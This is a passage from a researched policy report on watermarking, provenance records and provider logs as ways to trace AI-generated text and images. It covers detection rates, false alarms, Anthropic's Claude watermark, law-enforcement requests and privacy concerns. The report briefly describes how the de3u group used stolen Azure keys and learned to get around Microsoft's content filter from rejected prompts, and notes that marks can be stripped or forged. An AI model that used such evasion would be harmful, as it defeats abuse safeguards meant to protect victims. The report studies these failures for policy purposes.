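Outsiders can't switch off the watermark in Gemini or Claude to compare the results. In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) instead tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two downloadable models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They generated answers to 500 open-ended questions, and ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems, with and without the watermark. They set the detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts.

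| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Chance that marked prose scores higher than unmarked prose | 78% | 82% |
| Chance that marked code scores higher than unmarked code | 55% | 57% |

(The last two rows use full-length outputs. A coin toss would give 50%.)

The EU's Code of Practice requires a mark on texts of 200 tokens or more. At 200 tokens, this detector missed 61% of marked texts. A marked scam email of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, would have had a slightly better than even chance of being detected.

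The detector barely did better than chance on code. Most of the programs were short, and between 25% and 31% of them were identical with and without the watermark. Investigators can therefore expect little help from a text watermark when someone has used AI to write malicious software. The EU rules exempt source code from marking.

These figures could be too low or too high for the commercial systems. The detector took a simple average of the scores, and Dathathri and colleagues report that other ways of combining them find more marked text. But they also note that larger and more advanced models tend to put more of the probability on a single next word, which weakens the mark. Google and Anthropic could settle the question by publishing detection rates for their own products.

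Performance may also vary between languages. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text worked consistently across the languages they tried, but Nemecek and colleagues cite tests of watermarks in 11 languages that found uneven detection. Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Gets Flagged?* that neither the EU nor China requires companies to check whether performance varies between languages.

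### When most flags are wrong

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but its effect depends on how much of the text is marked. Suppose a website scans a million texts of 400 tokens each, and 1% of them carry the watermark:

| | Number of texts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | 10,000 | 5,900 (59%) |
| Unmarked | 990,000 | 9,900 (1%) |

The detector produces 15,800 flags, and only 37% of them are correct. The other 9,900 are false attributions to the AI system.

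If half of the million texts were marked, the same detector would produce 295,000 correct flags and 5,000 wrong ones, so 98% of its flags would be correct. A watermark is therefore much more useful for testing a text investigators already have reason to suspect than for searching everybody's writing.

A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more marked text. Nemecek and colleagues found that no company had disclosed how it sets the threshold or how often its detector wrongly flags ordinary text at scale.

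False alarms become more likely when a text has to be checked with several companies' detectors. If ten detectors each had a 1% false alarm rate and their errors were independent, an unmarked text would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one false match. Whoever runs the EU's planned shared search will need to allow for this.

### Signed records that come off with ordinary use

Picture, sound and video files can hold a more informative mark. Content Credentials, the signed records defined by the C2PA industry standard, work much like the signature on a phone call. When an image generator makes a picture, its software calculates a hash of the file's exact content and writes it into a record, along with the system's name, the time and statements such as "made by AI". The company then signs the record with a secret key and attaches it to the file.

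*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes how a social network could check the picture when someone posts it. The network would check the signature against a list of companies it trusts, confirm that the picture still matches the hash, and display a label such as "AI-generated image (verified)".

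The check fails if anyone has changed the picture or the record. If the record is missing, there is nothing to check, and the picture looks like the billions that never had one. Screenshots don't copy the record, and many programs drop it when a user crops a picture, saves it again or converts it to another format. Fritz notes that records often exceed 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the picture, so many websites strip them to save space.

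The woman in the fake nude picture would probably first see it as a screenshot from a friend or a copy on a social network. Either way, any record the app had attached could be gone, even if nobody had tried to hide where the picture came from.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the record is true. Fritz points out that C2PA doesn't require anyone to verify the statements in a record before signing it.

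A company can recover a lost record in two ways. It can hide a watermark in the pixels, containing a number that leads to a stored copy of the record. Or it can calculate a fingerprint, a summary of how the picture looks that changes little when someone resizes or compresses it, and search for a match among its stored fingerprints. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) favour combining signed records with watermarks.

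*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested openly available versions of watermarking and fingerprinting on altered copies of the same pictures. At least one of the two methods worked on 69% of the copies. The benchmark left out proprietary systems, which may do better.

In the same benchmark, the detectors for every version of the TrustMark watermark also gave false alarms, on between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked pictures. The remedy is to check a picture for a particular expected number instead of for any mark at all. This can confirm a suspicion, but an investigator who knows nothing about a picture's origin has no expected number to check for.

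Fingerprint searches get harder as the collection grows. With one false match allowed in 10 million comparisons, the best fingerprints recognised up to 75.5% of altered pictures. At that rate, a search through a billion stored pictures would still produce about 100 false matches. Maryland's database of cartridge cases had the same problem.

People can remove or forge every kind of mark described here. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a companion study for the Commission, concludes that no single method for text meets all of the AI Act's requirements.

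### One key for everyone, or one for each customer

As published, SynthID-Text can show only whether a text fits the pattern of a particular key. If a company uses one key for all its users, a match identifies the company's AI system but not the person who used it.

Other watermarks carry a message, such as the version of the model or an account number. Some image watermarks can hold 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion possible values, enough to give every user of even the largest service a separate number. Others hold 256 bits or more. Text watermarks hold less, because each word choice adds only a little evidence. Puccetti notes that longer messages go beyond Article 50, which requires only that people can detect AI content.

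A company could also identify customers without putting any message in the text. Suppose it gives Alice one key and Ben another. Both receive text that reads normally and contains no number or hidden character. Later the company runs its detector on an anonymous leaflet, once with each key. The leaflet averages 0.50 with Alice's key, the same as ordinary writing, but 0.56 with Ben's, which is far too high for chance in a long text, so it came from Ben's account. The identifying information is in the company's list of who has which key, a register like a printer maker's list of serial numbers and buyers.

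Giving each customer a separate key becomes less reliable as the number of customers grows. If the company tested a text against a million customers' keys with a 1% false alarm rate, about 10,000 would match by accident. To find one customer among a million, it would need a false alarm rate well below one in a million for each key, and therefore much longer texts. The method would work better for deciding which of five suspects had produced a document, or for identifying a large organisation among a few thousand.

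Instead of using an account-coded mark, a company can keep a log of its outputs, search it for the leaflet's wording, and find the account directly. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking research (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), lists the drawbacks of logs: they take storage, require companies to coordinate, expose private conversations, and don't cover models that people run on their own computers. But for a company that already keeps conversations, a log is simpler and more accurate than a watermark with a million keys. People worried about being traced through an AI service have more reason to ask about its logs than about its watermark.

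### Anthropic's rollout

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate, and that users couldn't turn this off. It did this to comply with the EU AI Act, but applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region, according to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). It has since been adding the watermark to older models. Claude also attaches Content Credentials to the pictures and other supported types of file it creates.

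Anthropic states that no one could use the watermark or its key to recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. The same applies to the credentials on files, which record only that Claude was involved.

Many users objected to Claude's watermark. Nemecek and colleagues describe online discussions, with thousands of participants, in which users said that it would spoil Claude's code, that it secretly identified them, that it was useless because people could easily remove it, and, contradicting this, that nobody could escape it. Some users cancelled their subscriptions. A tool advertised as removing the watermark collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objected on literary grounds that AI companies treat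 words as interchangeable.

The evidence on quality mostly supports Anthropic. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, the watermark changed prose no more than rerunning the model with different random numbers. Watermarked code from Gemma passed its tests slightly more often than unmarked code (61.8% against 61.4%), and code from Llama slightly less often (60.7% against 63.8%). Google earlier compared about 20 million live Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found no significant difference in how often users approved of them. But Google ran that comparison itself, and nobody outside Anthropic has been able to run a similar one on Claude.

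Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press officer who used Claude to tidy up or translate a human draft could end up with a document marked as AI. Anthropic replies that light proofreading changes few words and so leaves little or no detectable mark. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so someone who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English will get the same detector result as someone who asked Claude to write the whole essay. A match is evidence that Claude was involved, and a teacher or employer who treats it as proof of authorship will accuse some people wrongly.

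Whether the watermark identifies users depends on how Anthropic assigns its keys, which outsiders can't check because text looks equally ordinary whichever key produced it. Someone with two accounts might send the same requests from both and compare the patterns, but a difference would be weak evidence that each user has a separate key, since companies may change keys regularly for security. Finding no difference wouldn't show whether a third account has its own key.

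There is no evidence that Anthropic gives customers separate keys, and its denial is specific enough that the company would be seriously damaged if an employee showed it to be false. Nemecek and colleagues argue that only an auditor with access to the keys could confirm the denial, and that no accredited body exists to carry out such an audit. They don't accuse the company of lying.

Access to the detector is also limited. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, anyone can check a file for Content Credentials, but the text detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools can apply to use it, as can businesses that have to check their own Claude output. A student accused of using Claude may therefore depend on the accuser, or on Anthropic, to run the test. However, Young and colleagues warn that a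 public detector needs extra safeguards against people trying to defeat the mark. An independent body that could test disputed texts for the accused would address both concerns.

### How many systems mark their output

The most useful baseline comes from before the EU duty began. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) made pictures with 50 popular image generators and looked for machine-readable marks in the files, the documentation and any available code. They found marks for 19 of the generators (38%).

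| Type of generator | Tested | Marked at least some pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App or website uses another company's model through a paid connection | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 |
| App or website sells a model under its own brand without naming the developer | 15 | 3 |

The paper's summary calls these 38% "adequate", which is generous, since five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures and 12 used metadata, which is easy to lose. The researchers found no generator with both a signed record and a hidden watermark, the combination that the EU's Code now requires. Only nine generators could add a visible label, and five of those let users avoid it, for example by paying for a subscription.

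The 38% is a share of generators, not of pictures. ChatGPT and Gemini both marked their output and probably produced far more pictures than most of the small apps, so the share of AI pictures with a mark was probably higher. For people who want to avoid being traced, however, the number of generators that didn't mark their output matters more, and this sample alone included 31 of them in 2025.

The EU's marking duty has since taken effect, on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for older ones. Many of the largest AI companies have signed the Code, and Claude's text now carries a watermark. These changes should have raised coverage among large companies well above the 2025 level. But signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey since the duty began, so the current figure is unknown.

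In August 2026 the news site Indicator looked for public detection tools from 13 companies, including TikTok and the voice company ElevenLabs, and found them for only six. After 243 tests, it reported that only one detector had recognised every picture from its own company's generator. Indicator published the results on 12 August, ten days after the EU and Californian duties began, so some of the missing tools may have appeared later, although companies had known about both laws for well over a year.

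Social networks often fail to read the marks on AI content. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI pictures and videos on five networks, which labelled only 169 correctly. In March 2026 it repeated the audit with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Indicator reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 pictures.

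Part of the reason is that companies use different formats. IPTC explains that Meta's generator recorded the AI origin in a standard metadata field. Meta's Instagram read that field for some pictures, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. This is much easier to fix than a lost mark, because a network can start reading another metadata field with a software update. California's 2027 rules for large platforms give networks a reason to make that change.

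Large Chinese companies responded quickly to the country's labelling rules, but no one seems to have independently counted how many AI-generated files from China carry the required metadata, or how many keep it after being shared. Copying a paragraph from a Chinese chatbot into a message leaves out any metadata, and because watermarks are optional, the copied text may have no hidden mark.

Fortune reported in October 2026 that over 70% of 220 US campaign videos made at least partly with AI did not disclose it. The Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found the videos by 11 October. The figure doesn't measure compliance with the EU or Chinese rules, which weren't written for American campaign advertisements. The videos may contain hidden marks from the generators that produced them, but these marks inform voters only if a broadcaster or social network reads them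 and adds a label.

### Models that anyone can download

Models that people can download and run on their own computers are likely to remain the largest gap in coverage, even if every company complies. Developers such as Mistral, DeepSeek, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs publish such models. A company can watermark every output of a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't do this for copies running elsewhere.

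Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supplied watermarking software with some of their models. In the 2025 survey, Rijsbosch and colleagues found the software's mark in six generators whose operators hadn't mentioned it, but found no such mark in many other products built on the same companies' models. Some operators may have left the software out deliberately, while others may never have known about it.

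The EU AI Act requires the provider of a finished system to mark its output. This duty covers the operator of an app that makes nude pictures with a downloaded model, but that operator may be anonymous and outside Europe. They are also already breaking the law by offering the app, so they are unlikely to be careful about watermarks. When someone runs a model privately at home, no company is involved that could add a mark or keep a log.

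The woman's picture may therefore never have carried a mark, and a negative result from every detector wouldn't show that it was a real photograph. Police have the same problem with homemade guns, though the seller of a gun kit can put a serial number on it. For AI, the closest equivalent to that seller is the website that hosts the model, and California's rules will cover such websites from 2027.

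Developers can also build the mark into the model itself, so that no separate software is needed. Stable Signature adjusts the last stage of an image generator so that every picture it makes carries a hidden signature, even on a home computer. This would help with users who run the model unmodified. But anyone who downloads a model can modify it, and Puccetti notes that even an individual can retrain an open text model to behave differently. Models already released without a built-in mark also remain in circulation, like the guns Americans bought before California required microstamping.

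## How people who misuse AI are identified, and what tracing adds

When no detector finds a mark in the woman's picture, investigators have to start from another lead. In the best documented cases of AI misuse, they did so even when the output carried a mark. The lead was usually something a suspect had said, an account the provider could see, or a website that sold access. The provider's log sometimes helped them from there.

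### A warrant for a ChatGPT user

US agents tried for about a year, with little success, to identify the administrator of a child abuse site on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides the locations of sites and their visitors. They then got a possible lead when the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT in a chat with an undercover agent and described particular prompts and the responses to them, as Brewster (2025) reports in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*. The prompts seem to have been unrelated to the crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

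The agents obtained a warrant that asked OpenAI for the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. They couldn't give OpenAI an account name, so they gave it the text of one specific prompt and two long, specific responses. The warrant covered only an account that had entered that prompt and received those responses, so a false match was very unlikely. OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn examines the warrant in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (2025).

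Investigators traced the text to an account without using a watermark. A watermark could have shown only that ChatGPT wrote the responses, which the administrator had already told the undercover agent. Investigators needed a log that OpenAI could search by content and a suspect who had repeated the text to the agent.

heise online's *Precedent* credits the ChatGPT data with identifying the administrator, but the public evidence for this is thin. Police arrested a suspect, but what the spreadsheet contained is not public, and the undercover conversations could have given agents other clues to the suspect's identity.

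In another case, the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), the FBI already knew who the suspect was and could name the account. The prompts may have helped to prove what the suspect did, but they did not help identify the suspect.

### Stolen keys at Microsoft

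In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that someone was making prohibited pictures through its customers' accounts on the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses use OpenAI's models. The culprits had stolen API keys, which are strings of 52 letters and numbers that let a program use a paying customer's account. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group sold access in this way:

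1. A user typed a request into a program called de3u.
2. The program sent the request to a server that the group controlled.
3. The server passed it to Microsoft with a stolen key.
4. Microsoft's system made the picture, and the group's server saved a copy and sent the result back to the user.

Microsoft logs each request under the customer whose key was used, so an investigator who traced a request to an account would have found a company whose key had been stolen. Several of the victims were American businesses. Stricter identity checks at sign-up would only have made the false attribution more convincing.

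Microsoft marked the pictures with Content Credentials that named the Azure OpenAI Service, but the group's software could remove them and insert its own metadata. Even if the credentials had stayed intact, Microsoft could have learned from them only that its own service had made the pictures.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft then knew them only by the websites and tools they used. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on, and members began to talk once the case became public in January. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) shows that, in a channel Microsoft was monitoring, one person wrote that a member called Fiz had leaked a real first name on two code-sharing sites, and another posted a matching LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers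 to blame one another.

By the end of February 2025, Microsoft had named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. Microsoft doesn't say which evidence identified each person. According to the complaint, it found them through "investigation and discovery". Discovery can include court-backed demands for other companies' records, so network or payment records may have helped too.

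All the people Microsoft named had allegedly built or supplied the service. Microsoft also accused four of the service's users of making fake intimate pictures of celebrities, but knew them only by nicknames such as "dazz" and "jorge". Of the defendants, these four most resemble whoever made the woman's picture. The group may have had better records of them than Microsoft did, since the group's server logged prompts as it passed them on.

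### What each kind of evidence contributed

An account's requests can reveal a whole operation. In February 2026, OpenAI described a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI inferred from these reports that there was a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Marking ChatGPT's output could not have revealed the planned campaign against the prime minister, because ChatGPT produced no plan to mark.

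Carelessness also helps investigators. Lawfare, a website on security and law, cites research on a lone hacker who used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into at least 14 companies. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Escalate* (2026), an automated news summary, adds that the hacker hid poorly and exposed identifying personal information.

| Case | AI output | Provider log | Payment or network records | Other investigation |
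|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT warrant | Wording to search for | Matched the wording to an account | Agents requested payment data; result not public | Undercover chats supplied the wording |
| Grok warrant | No known part | Supplied the suspect's prompts | Not public | FBI already knew the suspect |
| Microsoft's suit | Removable mark naming Azure | Led to the robbed customers | Websites and servers identified the group's tools | Seizure, monitored chats and tips |
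| Chinese operation | No known part | Revealed the wider operation | Not public | Not public |

Similarly, phone companies' records led to the consultant behind the New Hampshire robocalls that used a fake Biden voice. These cases don't show how often each method works. They became public because a court unsealed a file or a company chose to publish, and a company that quietly closes an abusive account leaves no public record.

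### What providers keep, and who asks for it

AI companies hold two kinds of records that police want. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* calls them non-content data, such as a user's name, email address and payment history, and content, which is what the user typed or uploaded and what the system produced. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy*, in force since January 2026, requires American police to bring at least a subpoena for non-content data and a warrant for content.

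AI providers may not keep content for long. In its 2025 complaint, Microsoft said that it stored Azure OpenAI prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and stored none for customers allowed to turn the monitoring off. OpenAI will preserve an account's data for 90 days if American police ask, and for another 90 if they ask again, but it warns that the records may not exist without a request. If a victim finds a picture six weeks after somebody made it, the records may already be gone. China requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, but only for output without a visible label.

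Most accounts start with details the user supplies. Azure customers must give an accurate name, location and contact information, but that requirement doesn't prove the details are true. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models through its API. Ordinary ChatGPT accounts didn't need one. For a paid account, the payment card may be a better lead than the name typed at sign-up, because the bank that issued it will usually have checked its customer's identity.

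Identifying a user takes another step when the account belongs to a business, because the AI company may know which firm pays but not which employee typed a request. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* urges agencies to ask the customer directly where possible, which makes sense unless the customer is the suspect.

Requests to OpenAI have grown quickly:

| Requests to OpenAI | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
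|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| **Total** | 71 | 309 | 794 |

The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The total rose elevenfold in 18 months, partly because far more people use ChatGPT. In the second half of 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests, 83% of content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received 22 requests for user data in that period, after none in the previous six months, and provided data for nine. These totals exclude national security demands, which American companies may report only in broad ranges.

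The numbers are still small for services of this size. By comparison, Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, received 5,347 subpoenas and summonses in the United States alone in the second half of 2025. Damien Diggs, a former US Attorney, expects many more warrants like the ChatGPT one, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

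More than three-quarters of the 2026 requests sought non-content data, and OpenAI's policy requires police to identify the account clearly. Police therefore seem to use OpenAI mainly as they would an email company, to find out who is behind an account they have already discovered. The figures don't show how many requests concerned misuse of AI, since a request for a robbery suspect's chat history counts the same as one for a fraudster's fake pictures. They also don't show how many requests led police to a suspect they didn't already have.

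OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse material, in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes software that compares uploads with known abuse images and other software that looks for images nobody has catalogued. Such reports start with an account, so nobody has to trace an image found online back to the user. OpenAI's total doesn't show how many of the reports involved AI-made images or led to an arrest.

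The woman could go to court herself. OpenAI (2026) explains to civil litigants how to subpoena user data. Where the law allows, it notifies the user before disclosing anything, so whoever made the picture might learn of the case early. But she has to know which company to subpoena. A mark that identifies only the provider would be enough for that, and if she finds the mark within a few weeks, the log may still exist.

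### Where the logs fail

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Open models and illegal resellers both let attackers get around a provider's log, but in different ways.

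When people use a commercial AI model through a reseller, the provider can still read their requests and close the account, but it doesn't know who they are. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that many underground AI services are just new interfaces to commercial ones, or adapted versions of open models, and that some advertise reduced logging. If the service runs on a commercial model, the seller can limit only its own logs. The provider may still have every prompt, recorded under the reseller's account or a stolen one.

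An investigator would then have to trace the content from the AI company to the reseller and from the reseller to the user, much as the Industry Traceback Group follows a robocall. Unlike a phone company, an illegal reseller won't cooperate, so police would have to seize its server. A reseller can also have many users. One tip to Microsoft's lawyers described a go-between service with more than 3,500.

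Open models that people run privately leave no provider log, and they are approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that an official at the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at perhaps five to seven months. If that is right, criminals can get a similar hacking ability without a provider log about half a year after it appears in a leading company's system. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that outsiders will see less of what sophisticated attackers do as those attackers stop using hosted models.

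Logs will remain useful against people who don't switch from commercial models to open ones. The hacker who attacked 14 companies used commercial models, and the NCSC doesn't say what share of attackers use open models. Investigators also still have the kinds of evidence they used before AI, such as the address an intruder's commands come from and where stolen money goes.

Borders cause a different problem, because the log exists but police can't get it quickly. OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company. If French police want a French user's records, OpenAI's policy generally requires them to use a government-to-government procedure with Ireland. OpenAI's American company answers some foreign requests directly and refers others to treaty procedures, which can take months. By then, the records may be gone unless someone asked the company to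 preserve them. Even with quick access to records, an American court couldn't have reached the defendant in Microsoft's case who was in Iran.

### Whose safeguards failed

Regulators don't always need to find the user. When they enforce the EU's prohibition on intimate fakes, a mark that names the provider shows them which company to investigate. The mark identifies the right provider even if the user stole someone else's account. In the Microsoft case, investigators who traced the content to the account holder would have blamed a victim, but the Content Credentials correctly named Azure.

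Once a provider knows that its system made a picture, it can search its log for the request and find out why the safeguards allowed it. The user may have found wording that the filter missed, or the customer may have had weaker filters, since Microsoft lets some approved customers control their own. In the de3u case, someone had stolen a key, and the software also helped the group learn how to get around Microsoft's filter by reporting which prompts it rejected. The mark would be identical in all these cases, so the regulator needs the company's records to tell them apart.

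Counting marks to compare companies is riskier. Suppose a victims' hotline receives 220 marked fake nudes in a month, with these invented figures:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes found with the company's mark | 200 | 20 |
| Share of marks that survive | 80% | 20% |
| Estimated fakes, including those that lost their mark | 250 | 100 |
| All pictures the company generated | 100 million | 5 million |
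| Fakes per million pictures | 2.5 | 20 |

The raw count makes A look ten times worse than B, but A's true rate is one-eighth of B's. A regulator that published only the raw count would punish A for having more users and a more durable mark, and give every company a reason to make its marks fragile. A fair comparison requires each company's total output and an independent test of how well its marks survive.

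Someone could also forge a mark to blame a company. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) points out that most AI watermarks use the same key to add the mark and to detect it. Anyone who gets the key can therefore put a company's mark on content its system never made. One forged picture could mislead a regulator about an incident, though it would hardly affect a count of millions of pictures.

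### Measuring how much AI content circulates

That difference between one item and millions is central to Susser and colleagues' argument. They agree with critics that watermarks are poor evidence about a single essay or picture, but think both critics and enthusiasts have been asking the wrong question. They compare watermarks to wastewater testing, which shows how far a disease has spread in a town without diagnosing anyone. A university could use watermarks to estimate how much of its students' work comes from AI, then change how it sets exams instead of accusing individuals.

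They give three main reasons:

- **Errors.** A professor who hears that an essay is 68% likely to contain AI text may treat that as proof of cheating. Across thousands of essays, a weak signal can still give a good estimate of the total.
- **Evasion.** Removing one watermark may be easy, but removing them from a whole platform's content is hard. People also have less reason to try if nobody will punish them individually.
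- **Coverage.** A few companies generate much of the world's AI content, so persuading them to use watermarks would cover a large share of it.

The first reason holds up well in the earlier example of a website scanning a million texts, where most of the detector's 15,800 flags were wrong. Someone who knows the detection rate (59%) and the false alarm rate (1%) can still correct for the errors:

Share marked = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

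This gives (1.58% − 1%) ÷ (59% − 1%) = 1%, the share of texts that carried the mark. The detector therefore gives the right total, even though using it to accuse individuals would have wronged thousands of writers.

However, the correction depends on knowing the false alarm and detection rates. If the true false alarm rate were 1.2%, the detector would flag about 17,800 texts and the estimate would rise to 1.3%, a third too high. The same mistake has little effect when half of the texts carry a mark. The detection rate is harder to determine. Susser and colleagues consider watermark detection largely calibrated by design, because the same system inserts and detects the mark. That is a good argument about false alarms, but the detection rate also depends on how much people later edit the text, which the designer doesn't control. If editing halved the detection rate without anyone noticing,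 the estimate would fall by about half.

Watermark counts also include only marked content. If people moved from Claude or Gemini to open models, the measured share could fall while the true share rose. Susser and colleagues acknowledge such gaps but expect them to be small compared with the major providers' output. That is plausible for student essays but less so for fake nudes, whose makers have good reason to choose a tool that doesn't mark its pictures.

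Music streaming is one of Susser and colleagues' two main scenarios, and figures from Deezer, a streaming service, allow a test of it. In October 2026, Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These made up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of the streams of such tracks were fraudulent, meaning that someone had faked plays to collect royalties. If that share still held, genuine plays of fully AI-generated tracks would make up as little as 0.15–0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

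These figures strongly support measuring whole platforms. Judging a single song could not show that AI music makes up a large share of uploads but barely reaches listeners, or that much of the problem is fraud. The figures also support Susser and colleagues' point about access. Deezer could produce them because it has records of every upload and play, which an outside researcher would lack even with a perfect detector.

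They are weaker support for watermarks, though. Deezer built its own detector, which looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound, so it didn't need cooperation from the generators' makers. A watermark might be more reliable, especially as generators improve and leave fewer traces. But a watermark in a song can't show whether a person or a bot played it, so the fraud figure had to come from listening data.

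Besides measuring AI music, Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so it has to judge each song individually. A musician whose song is mislabeled can lose listeners, and the penalty gives uploaders a reason to disguise AI tracks. The advantage that Susser and colleagues expect from leaving individuals alone therefore lasts only as long as a platform doesn't act on what it finds. A platform could preserve that advantage by testing a random sample of tracks for its statistics and deleting the individual results.

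### Questions that output marks can't answer

Marks can help only if someone finds the output. If a chatbot helps somebody plan an attack, the advice may never leave the conversation. In the attacks the NCSC described, the victim sees an intruder in its network rather than a document that might carry a watermark.

A refused request doesn't produce a marked file either. If a picture generator blocks 99 of every 100 requests for fake nudes, the public sees only the one picture that gets through. Pictures found online don't show a regulator what share of requests was blocked, so it has to test the generator or inspect the company's records of blocked requests.

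A mark also can't show whether the woman consented to the picture, whether the company knew about a weakness in its filter, or whether it ignored earlier complaints. The answers would be in messages, test results and complaint files, which an AI company could keep without recording who made every picture.

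## How tracing becomes surveillance, and what limits it

A log that helps police find whoever made a fake nude could also help a government find whoever drew a cartoon of its president. Critics of traceability argue that tracing AI output would mainly enable surveillance. Their argument has four premises:

1. Offenders who are determined to avoid a trace will manage it.
2. Ordinary users won't try to avoid it, so they stay traceable.
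3. Once someone has stored the links between people and content, others will find new uses for them.
4. People who know they are traceable speak less freely.

Earlier cases support the claim that determined offenders can evade tracing. People who wanted an untraceable gun built one at home, and fraudsters used SIM cards registered in other people's names. But many offenders are careless, like the administrator of the dark-web abuse site who repeated ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent.

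Ordinary users have stayed traceable where they didn't know about a mark or had no reason to remove it, as with printer dots. AI text may be different. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026) points out that users who feel watched paraphrase their text to weaken the watermark, so a more accurate watermark gives people more reason to destroy it. If many ordinary users did this, the watermark would expose fewer of them but also be less useful for labelling AI text.

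Several tracing systems were later put to new uses. Europol went from tracing counterfeit banknotes to tracing forged documents, and India extended its rule on finding a message's first sender to cover AI-made pictures. But ATF says it still can't search gun dealers' electronic records by a buyer's name, so such expansion isn't inevitable. Susser and colleagues think watermarks that encode a user's account would repeat what happened in online advertising, where companies began using harmless digital traces to track people.

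The Korean evidence on speech is mixed. Posting fell on one portal just after the real-name rule began, but more than doubled on another over six months. Those studies counted public comments, a method that can't detect when people decide not to ask a chatbot about an illness, a debt or trouble with the law.

Even if all four premises are true, it doesn't follow that tracing mainly enables surveillance. Whether it does depends on how many careless offenders there are, how much harm they do, and how often anyone looks up an innocent person. A defender of tracing can reply that a scheme is worthwhile if it catches enough careless offenders and strict rules keep people from reading everyone else's records.

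I find this reply only partly convincing, because careless people usually leave other evidence too.

Reality Winner had emailed a news site from her work computer, so investigators could find her without the printer's tracking dots. If a legislature loosens the rules on access to records, the looser rules apply to every record that still exists, including those created under the stricter rules. Storing fewer records therefore protects people more dependably than storing many under strict access rules, though investigators also solve fewer cases.

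### WITNESS's seven scenarios

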